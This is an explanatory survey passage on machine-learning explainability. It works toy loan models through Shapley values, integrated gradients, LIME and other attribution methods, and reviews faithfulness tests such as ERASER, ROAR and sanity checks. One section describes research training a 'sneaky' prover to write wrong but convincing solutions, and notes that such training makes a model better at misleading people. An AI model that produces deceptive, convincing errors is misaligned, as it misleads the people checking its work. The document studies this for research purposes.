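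The concept layer sits on top of a 32-layer transformer that is no more readable than any other, and Guide Labs says it doesn't claim the whole model is understandable. It defines an attribution as faithful if it correctly predicts the effects of changes similar to those in the model's training. Attributions to the concept layer can meet that definition even if nobody knows how the network selected the concepts. If Steerling were assessing a loan application, a loan officer might see that "financial hardship" lowered the score for "approve", but not whether the network had inferred hardship from the applicant's debts or from their address.

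### The legibility tax

Language models also write out solutions, which people can check without understanding the network. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a solution legible if people can follow it well enough to spot any errors. Legibility differs from interpretability, because a clear and correct proof may not show how the model found it, but there is a similar trade-off. When the team, then at OpenAI, trained a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems, it became more accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions harder to judge.

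They tried to prevent this with a game between a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier. In each round:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong but still convincing.
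3. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the new solutions, so it learns to catch the latest tricks.

After training, the helpful prover was more accurate than the initial model but less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. This gap, called the legibility tax, shrank in later rounds but did not disappear. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions correctly more often, even though only the small verifier had judged solutions during training.

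The loss in accuracy arises in practice, when one model has to learn both to solve problems and to explain its solutions clearly. The goal itself doesn't require this loss. In the formal version of the game, a helpful prover always gets a higher reward for a correct solution than for a wrong one, however convincing the wrong one is, so a prover that could always find a correct solution would have no reason to offer a wrong one.

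Legibility training produces clear solutions, but it also produces a model that is better at misleading people. As the sneaky prover improved, people became worse at spotting its errors. The method also needs problems with known answers, but the answers are unknown in many of the cases where people would most want to check a model's work.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes splitting the work between two models. Developers first train a solver purely for accuracy and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learns to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a less capable system can check, without changing the answers. If the translator succeeds, the final answers are as accurate as the solver's, but developers must train and run an extra model. When the solver is wrong, a good translation should keep the error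 and make it easier to find. However, a translator may produce a clean argument for the solver's answer that has little to do with how the solver reached it.

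## What do post hoc explanation methods compute?

A lender that keeps its most accurate black box can still produce reasons for each decision. Most methods for doing this compute a feature attribution, which assigns each feature a number for its share in one prediction. The methods define that share differently, so they can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

Two made-up loan models illustrate the differences. Each uses two facts, whether an applicant has late payments ($x_1$) and whether they have high debt ($x_2$), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The AND model rejects an applicant (output 1) only if both are true. The OR model rejects an applicant if at least one is true. Both models reject an applicant with late payments and high debt, who asks why. Most of the methods also need a baseline, a value that stands for a feature's absence, which here is "no" for both features.

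### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Leave-one-out ablation sets one feature to its baseline, keeps the others and records how much the output changes:

$$\text{effect}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ at its baseline})$$

In the AND model, removing either feature reverses the rejection, so each feature gets $1 - 0 = 1$. In the OR model, removing either one changes nothing, so each gets $1 - 1 = 0$. The zeros are correct but odd, since the model rejected the applicant because of these features. They arise because either feature alone is enough for rejection.

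Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by testing features in every combination. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain them with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the amount that their arrival adds to the profit, averaged over every order in which the employees could arrive. For a model with a set $D$ of $d$ features, let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in $S$ are present:

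$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. With two features there are two orders, and the table shows how much each feature adds to the output.

| Order | AND: late payments | AND: high debt | OR: late payments | OR: high debt |
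|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| High debt first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two models get the same explanation. But someone rejected by the AND model could get the loan by fixing either problem, while someone rejected by the OR model would have to fix both.

Leave-one-out and Shapley values differ in how they count an interaction, an effect that appears only when both features are present. AND is $x_1x_2$ and OR is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, where the product $x_1x_2$ is the interaction. Leave-one-out counts the whole interaction towards each feature, so each feature gets 1 for AND and $1 - 1 = 0$ for OR. Shapley values count half of it towards each, so each feature gets 0.5 for AND and $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for OR.

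Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a popular explanation method called SHAP on Shapley values. They considered all attributions that add up one number per feature, and proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions:

- The numbers account for the whole prediction.
- An absent feature gets zero.
- A feature's number never falls when the model changes in a way that makes the feature contribute more, whatever the other features are.

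Leave-one-out fails the first condition. Its numbers add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR, although the output differs from the baseline output by 1 in both cases. The proof is a good reason to use Shapley values for dividing a prediction into shares, but it doesn't show that a rejected applicant needs those shares. It also applies only after someone has defined $v(S)$, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, features can't simply be absent from a model's input the way players can be absent from a game.

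### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes very slightly. For a linear model, it is the feature's weight. For the AND formula, the gradient for late payments is $x_2$, which is 1 for this applicant. For the OR formula, it is $1 - x_2$, which is 0. These match the leave-one-out results, but they depend on how the model behaves at feature values between yes and no, which no applicant has. A different formula could give the same four decisions but different gradients.

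Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, object that a gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. Suppose a risk score rises with each late payment up to the fifth and then levels off. For a customer with eight late payments the gradient is zero, even though late payments are the reason for the high score. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and multiplies it by the change in the feature:

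$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the rejected applicant, the line runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The gradient along it is $\alpha$ for AND and $1-\alpha$ for OR, and both average 0.5. The results always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

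Integrated gradients equal the Shapley values here, but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first number is smaller all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so integrated gradients attribute the entire output of 1 to it. Shapley values attribute 0.5 to each number, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

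### Surrogates, fidelity and LIME

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a black box. To build a global surrogate, a developer runs the black box on many inputs and trains a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to predict its outputs instead of the real outcomes. The surrogate's fidelity is how closely it reproduces those outputs. A tree with 95% fidelity makes the same decision as the black box for 95 applicants in 100, but it may use different features. If postcode is strongly correlated with debt, a tree that uses only postcode can have high fidelity to a model that uses only debt.

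LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a surrogate to the neighbourhood of one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the input by removing random parts of it, such as words from a text or patches from an image.
2. Run the black box on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger for copies closer to the original.
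4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the black box's outputs, and present its coefficients as the explanation.

The linear model $g$ minimises the weighted error

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $D$ is the distance between the copy $z$ and the original $x$, and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that labeled newsgroup posts as Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. They then found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of which were in the atheism class. These figures confirm that the data contained a misleading cue, but they don't measure how much the classifier relied on it.

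For the two loan models, suppose LIME samples all four combinations of features equally often and uses straight-line distance. Each feature's coefficient is then $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ for AND and 1 minus that for OR, where $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. A width of 1 gives 0.73 for AND and 0.27 for OR. A very narrow neighbourhood gives 1 and 0, like leave-one-out, and a very wide one gives 0.5 for both, like Shapley values. Changing the width can therefore move LIME's result from one of the two earlier explanations to the other.

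Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the weights depend on how many features a copy keeps. With $M$ features in total and $|z|$ of them present, the required weight is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

The weight is infinite when all or none of the features are present, which forces the surrogate to match the black box exactly in those two cases. This version is called KernelSHAP.

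### Counterfactuals and attention weights

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would change the decision:

$$\min_{x'} D(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \ne f(x)$$

For the AND model, the applicant could clear up either the late payments or the debt, while for the OR model they would have to do both. The explanation therefore distinguishes the two models, and the applicant can also learn from it what to do. But somebody has to decide how to measure the size of a change, for example whether paying off a debt is smaller than a year without late payments. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) notes that methods for finding such changes assume a fixed model, so the advice may be out of date if the lender retrains the model before the applicant returns.

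With transformers, people sometimes read attention weights as importance. For a query $q$ and keys $k_j$, each a list of $m$ numbers, the weight on token $j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{m}}}{\sum_l e^{q\cdot k_l/\sqrt{m}}}$$

Each attention weight measures only how much of a token's value one attention head passes on at one step. It is not the token's share of the prediction, even though the weights are positive and add up to 1. Two networks could make identical decisions with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in one and 0.9 and 0.1 in the other, if the second network gives the lightly weighted token a value nine times as large. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights can still count as explanations.

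### The same rejection, explained six ways

| Method | Question | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | What if only this feature were absent? | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient | What would a tiny change in this feature do? | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | How much does this feature add on average, over all orders? | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | How much does it add along a straight line from the baseline? | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
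| LIME, width 1 | Which linear model fits best nearby? | 0.73 and 0.73 | 0.27 and 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Fix either | Fix both |

Each of these results is the correct answer to a different question, so a person who sees only "late payments: 0.5" can't interpret it without knowing the method. They also can't determine the model from the numbers, because models that compute different things can have the same explanation.

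### Choices that change the numbers

Even with one method, the result depends on the baseline. Instead of "no" for both features, the baseline can be the average output over a dataset in which all four combinations are equally common. The SHAP documentation then gives 0.375 per feature for AND and 0.125 for OR. The average output is 0.25 for AND and 0.75 for OR, which leaves 0.75 for AND and 0.25 for OR to divide between the two features.

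SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function* shows how much Shapley values can change with the baseline. It uses a simulated shipwreck, loosely based on the Titanic, in which all women and children survive and all men die. The model correctly predicts that a young boy survives. The table shows the Shapley values for his two features with baselines drawn from different groups of passengers.

| Comparison group | Being young | Being male |
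|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.385 | −0.145 |
| People who died | 1 | 0 |
| People who survived | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Young women | 0 | 0 |

Every row uses the same model and the same boy, and only the comparison group changes. Compared with the people who died, his age accounts for the whole difference in prediction, but compared with young women there is no difference to explain. A lender could likewise compare a rejected applicant with all applicants or only with successful ones, and should tell the applicant which group it used. For images, a black baseline is common, but it can't give black pixels any credit because replacing them with black changes nothing.

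Correlated features raise another difficulty. Suppose a lender sends a warning letter to every customer who pays late and nobody else. A model outputs 1 for customers who pay late and 0 for the rest, and ignores the letters. Half the customers pay late, so the average output is 0.5.

Interventional (or marginal) Shapley values fill in a missing feature with values from randomly chosen customers. Knowing that a customer received a letter leaves the expected output at 0.5, so late payments get 0.5 and the letter gets 0. Conditional Shapley values use only customers who match on the known features. Knowing about the letter then raises the expected output to 1, because everyone who got one paid late. Whichever feature is added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 0.25 when averaged over both orders.

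The interventional version shows which features the model uses, but it tests the model on customers who can't exist, such as one who pays on time and gets a letter. The training data contain no such customers, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary. The conditional version uses realistic customers but can give credit to features that the model ignores. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that didn't use body mass index, yet conditional Shapley values made the index look important because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) call interventional methods true to the model and conditional ones true to the data.

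The better choice depends on the purpose. A developer looking for a bug needs to know which features the model uses. A regulator who suspects that a model discriminates through correlated features may prefer the conditional version, because it can reveal a link with a protected characteristic that the model doesn't take as an input. The conditional version is harder to calculate, since few or no customers may match on many features at once. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that it is highly sensitive to sparse data. The name SHAP can refer to either version. Lundberg and Lee defined it with conditional averages, but to make it easier to calculate, they suggested assuming that the features are independent, which gives the interventional version.

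Random sampling also introduces error. Computing exact Shapley values generally requires evaluating every combination of features, about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30, so KernelSHAP and similar methods evaluate only a random selection. Estimating the value of 0.5 in the AND model from 100 random orders would give a typical error of 0.05, which is enough to swap the ranks of two features with similar values. More samples reduce this error, but not the differences that come from the baseline or from correlated features. Some methods for tree models avoid sampling error by using the structure of the trees.

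### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how much these differences matter to people who use the methods. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists minded when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

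Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, they used each method to rank the seven features for each defendant, then calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings. In 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the correlation was negative for multiple defendants, meaning that the features one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other.

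Disagreement was worse for a network that sorted news articles by topic. For each pair of methods, Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words and counted how many had the same rank in both lists. For most pairs, fewer than one in ten did. This test is strict, because moving the top word to the bottom of a list shifts every other word by one place and gives a score of zero. They found slightly less disagreement with more lenient measures. Their measure of shared top features is too lenient on COMPAS, where any two lists of five features out of seven must have at least three in common.

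On images, agreement depended on which methods were compared. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both work with patches of an image, ranked the patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which work with single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement in any of these tests, because Krishna and colleagues used far more samples than usual or kept adding them until the explanations stopped changing.

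A user study tested how people choose between conflicting explanations. The participants were 25 researchers and practitioners, about half of whom had also taken part in the interviews. They saw pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions, selected because the two explanations disagreed strongly. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, but chose gradients multiplied by the input in only 7%. The common reasons were that one method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

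Intuition is a particularly poor reason to choose an explanation, because a person who picks whichever one looks right will tend to reject one that reveals a fault in the model, such as reliance on an irrelevant word. Fourteen participants said they had met disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of them settled these with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no clear way to do so. Only two suggested measuring something like fidelity. The samples are small, but nothing in them suggests that practitioners have a shared procedure.

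Later work has mostly tried to explain the disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes it to how methods handle interactions and correlated features, the two differences in the loan examples. It divides the data into regions where interactions and correlations have little influence, so that the methods give similar results within each region. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution depends on assumptions such as the baseline, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist would let readers see whether two explanations conflict or measure different things, though it wouldn't make the methods agree.

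*XALIGN* (2026) compares LIME, KernelSHAP and a version of SHAP for tree models on German credit data. The methods sometimes gave the same feature opposite signs, but they showed similar patterns for loan duration, loan amount and the status of the applicant's checking account. *XALIGN* treats such agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. Looking harder at a prediction when the methods conflict is reasonable, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Shapley values and integrated gradients agree perfectly on both loan models, but neither method shows whether the applicant has to fix one problem or two.

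## Do feature attributions pass tests of faithfulness?

No feature attribution method passes every test of faithfulness. A method can do almost perfectly on one kind of network and little better than chance on another, and the tests themselves can give misleading results.

Jacovi and Goldberg, who separate faithfulness from plausibility, also warn against judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would trust the sensible-looking explanations more, so they would get better at deciding which answers to accept, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

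Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out, and a critic can nearly always find an input where it goes wrong. Much of the research up to 2020 consisted of such counterexamples. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. A lender might find, for instance, that a method is faithful enough for applicants with ordinary records but not for those with unusual ones.

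### Agreement and validity

To measure how faithful an explanation is, we have to decide what a faithful explanation should get right. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs set two conditions in their 2026 paper on the language model Steerling-8B.

The first, agreement, is that the explanation predicts what happens when somebody changes the input or the model. If $\Delta\ell$ is the actual change in the output score and $\hat\Delta\ell$ is the change that the explanation implies, the two must differ by no more than a chosen tolerance $\xi$:

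$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

For example, if an explanation attributes 2.0 points of the "approve" score to a word, hiding that word should lower the score by about 2.0.

The second condition, validity, is that training prepared the model for the change. A network that was never trained on text with hidden words may react to the gap itself rather than to the loss of the word.

Madsen and colleagues argue that standard methods don't guarantee both agreement and validity. Gradients can fail on agreement because they describe the effect of a tiny change in a feature, while people usually want to know what would happen without it. SHAP and similar methods can fail on validity because they replace features with values such as zeros, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

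Agreement also depends on which changes the explanation is supposed to predict. The AND loan model rejects only applicants with both problems. Leave-one-out gives each feature a score of 1, which correctly predicts the effect of removing either feature but not of removing both. Shapley values of 0.5 each correctly predict only the effect of removing both. No pair of scores predicts all three effects, so calling an attribution faithful means little without specifying which changes it should predict.

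### Deleting the highlighted words

The simplest test deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, use two versions. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted answer for a text $x$, let $r$ be the highlighted words, and let $x \setminus r$ be the text without them:

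$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Suppose a model gives a film review a 95% probability of being positive. The probability falls to 40% without the words that the explanation highlights, and to 90% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.55, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score.

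For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. The table shows comprehensiveness on the five datasets for which they used a BERT-based model.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Fact-checking | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
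| Reading comprehension | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

LIME did best on all five, and attention weights usually did only slightly better than random scores. But LIME has an advantage because it computes its scores by removing words, which is almost exactly what the test does.

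The test's validity is also doubtful. A review with half its words missing is out of distribution for a model trained on complete reviews, so the model may become less confident because the text is strange rather than because important words are gone.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this problem can be. They took an image network that was right on 76.68% of ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was therefore still there, so the first network must have failed largely because the pictures were unfamiliar.

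Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains a new network after each removal:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with an average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means a better attribution.

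Hooker and colleagues applied this to 18 variants of attribution methods on three image datasets, and trained five networks for each altered dataset. Gradients and integrated gradients did worse than picking pixels at random. So did guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as it works back through the network. SmoothGrad was no better. Two related methods did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients for the noisy copies of the image before averaging them, and VarGrad measures how much those gradients vary.

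*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later reported an experiment on small images in which some popular methods also did poorly. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP for neural networks, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the attribution explains the original network and the test measures the accuracy of a new one. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the test therefore indicates the key features in the dataset more than what a particular model does. Suppose a network recognises wolves only by the snow behind them, and an attribution correctly highlights the snow. If the snow is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the wolf itself, so accuracy stays high and the correct attribution gets a bad score.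 Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant cue is removed, which is why they tested several levels of removal.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023, updated 2026) found a more serious fault in ROAR in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They removed half of each bird photograph in two ways, without using any information about a model. A retrained network was right 71.0% of the time when they removed scattered random pixels, but only 28.2% of the time when they removed one random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels can make up for scattered gaps but not for a large hole, so ROAR favours any attribution that highlights solid blocks.

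They then blurred the maps that attribution methods produce. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. But it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across datasets, methods and amounts removed, and the average score on ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce ROAR's biases, in 78 of 81. Some of the differences were small.

This makes the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad harder to interpret, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. It doesn't obviously explain why plain gradients did worse than even a random choice of pixels. That result may come from a different flaw in the test, which *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out: the retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels.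 If the gaps trace the outline of a bird, the network can use them to detect the bird's position and shape.

### Randomising the model

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the attribution maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

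When the network's weights were randomized, the maps from plain gradients changed a lot, as did those from GradCAM, which highlights regions of an image using the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model. The maps had looked convincing because they traced the object in the photograph.

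After several blocks of layers were randomized, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but its positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the photograph stays visible in the map whatever the weights are. Someone judging the map by eye could easily mistake it for a real explanation.

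Passing this test does little to show that a method is faithful. A method that used the model's weights to generate random noise would pass, because the noise would change with the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how the weights are randomised, and suggested that maps may change partly because random weights make gradients noisier.

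Failing the test is also less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients passed. When a photograph has a single prominent object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, so comparing them can't show whether the method is at fault.

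### Planting a known answer

None of these tests compares an attribution with a right answer, because nobody knows what the network uses. Researchers can create a known answer by training a network to rely on a cue they planted. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added texts with made-up tokens to datasets of film reviews and online comments. In the simplest case, a single token determined the label, and in another, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

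They checked that the networks had learned the shortcut by testing them on texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens. Networks trained with the shortcut were right at least 99.7% of the time, while those trained without it were right half the time, no better than guessing. A faithful attribution should therefore rank the planted tokens first. The table shows how many of the planted tokens the methods ranked highest for short film reviews. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word, and BERT is a transformer.

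| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 95% | 51% | 99% | 100% |
| Gradient (mean) | 28% | 28% | 41% | 42% |
| Gradient times input | 100% | 92% | 29% | 31% |
| Integrated gradients | 100% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| LIME | 100% | 85% | 98% | 77% |

The best method for one network was among the worst for the other. Small details mattered just as much. The gradient for a token is a list of numbers, which the method has to reduce to one score, such as its length or its mean. For a gradient of (3, −3), the length is 4.2 but the mean is 0. On BERT, using the length instead of the mean raised the success rate for a single token from 41% to 99%. Integrated gradients are just as sensitive to the choice of baseline, and the table shows them with one of the better baselines.

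This test is the most convincing because it has a right answer, which the researchers verified. It also supports Jacovi and Goldberg's view that a method can be faithful enough for one model and task without being faithful in general. But a planted token determines the label by itself, whereas most real predictions combine many weak clues. A method that finds the token may still score words' contributions inaccurately when no single word is decisive.

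### Finding a cue without knowing what it is

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used the same approach on images. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs, always in images of one class. They compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted cue, using a scale on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

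On hand X-rays, the maps for a network that relied on the tag matched the ideal map with scores of 0.65 to 0.81. The maps for a normal network that ignored the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same images. On dog images, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the tag. All the attribution methods performed poorly with the blurred background, even when the network relied on it.

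Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 without explanations. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not people knew that there might be such a cue. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, knew about possible cues and used TCAV, which measures how much a network relies on concepts chosen in advance.

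In practice, a developer usually doesn't know which cue to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some kinds of explanation may still be effective even then. Kauffmann and colleagues' study of a COVID-19 classifier supports this, since their maps pointed to written annotations on the X-rays. But experienced researchers made that discovery, and Adebayo and colleagues' study suggests that most users wouldn't have made it.

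### The dispute over attention weights

In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights are not explanations, although they seem to provide one without a separate method because the network calculates them anyway. For individual texts, they found very different attention patterns that left the network's prediction almost unchanged. If a network would give the same answer while attending to quite different words, its actual attention pattern is a poor explanation of that answer.

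Wiegreffe and Pinter objected the same year that altering the weights for one text at a time doesn't produce a working model, because a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters. Their stricter test was to train a complete second network that made the same predictions with different attention. As Jacovi and Goldberg describe the exchange, this method can also produce counterexamples, but Wiegreffe and Pinter found that some attention weights do carry useful information about the model's behaviour.

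According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the two sides relied on different assumptions. Jain and Wallace assumed that similar decisions on similar inputs should have similar explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful, because two networks can compute the same output in different ways. If they do, their explanations ought to differ, so finding a second network with different attention doesn't show that the first network's explanation is wrong.

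The deletion test gives more direct evidence. DeYoung and colleagues found that deleting the words with the most attention affected predictions little more than deleting random words on four of the five datasets in the table. Yet attention often matched the words people marked as important. On film reviews, attention scored 0.42 for matching people's choices, compared with 0.28 for LIME and 0.26 for random scores. On this evidence, attention weights are more plausible than LIME's scores but less faithful.

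One reason to expect this is that attention applies to a network's intermediate results and not to the words themselves, as Madsen and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on new paradigms. Earlier layers have already mixed information between positions. In the phrase "not very good", the position of "good" may carry the meaning of "not", so a large weight there doesn't mean that the word "good" mattered most. The 2019 dispute concerned recurrent networks with one attention layer on top. Current language models have many attention layers, so information has more chances to mix.

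Attention weights alone are not a reliable measure of which words matter, though they aren't meaningless. People can also deliberately make many kinds of explanation misleading, as Adebayo and colleagues noted in 2018, so a convincing explanation from someone with a reason to hide a fault is weak evidence.

### Do the tests agree with one another?

The tests on images covered some of the same methods, so we can compare their results. The last two columns show how closely maps of hand X-rays matched the ideal map of the planted tag.

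| Method | Randomisation (2018) | Removal with retraining | Network uses tag | Network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Passes | Worse than random | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | Passes with shuffled labels | Worse than random | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Worse than random | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails | Worse than random | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The tests give conflicting results. Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test but was the best at highlighting a tag that the network used. It was also the most likely to highlight a tag that the network ignored. Both results make sense for a method that traces edges, since a printed tag has sharp edges. The difference between the last two columns is a better measure. It is 0.21 for integrated gradients and 0.20 for guided backpropagation, but only 0.09 for plain gradients, which passed the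 randomisation test.

Some disagreement between the tests is reasonable because they measure different things. Randomisation checks whether an explanation depends at all on what the model learned. Retraining measures how much information about the label the highlighted pixels contain, and a planted cue shows whether the method can find one decisive feature. A developer who wants to find misleading cues should give most weight to the planted-cue test, provided it includes a model that ignores the cue.

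More recently, researchers have largely given up on finding one decisive test. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score isn't by itself evidence that an attribution contains more information about the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, argues that no single kind of explanation or measure is enough for every task, and proposes frameworks that check explanations for several properties at once.

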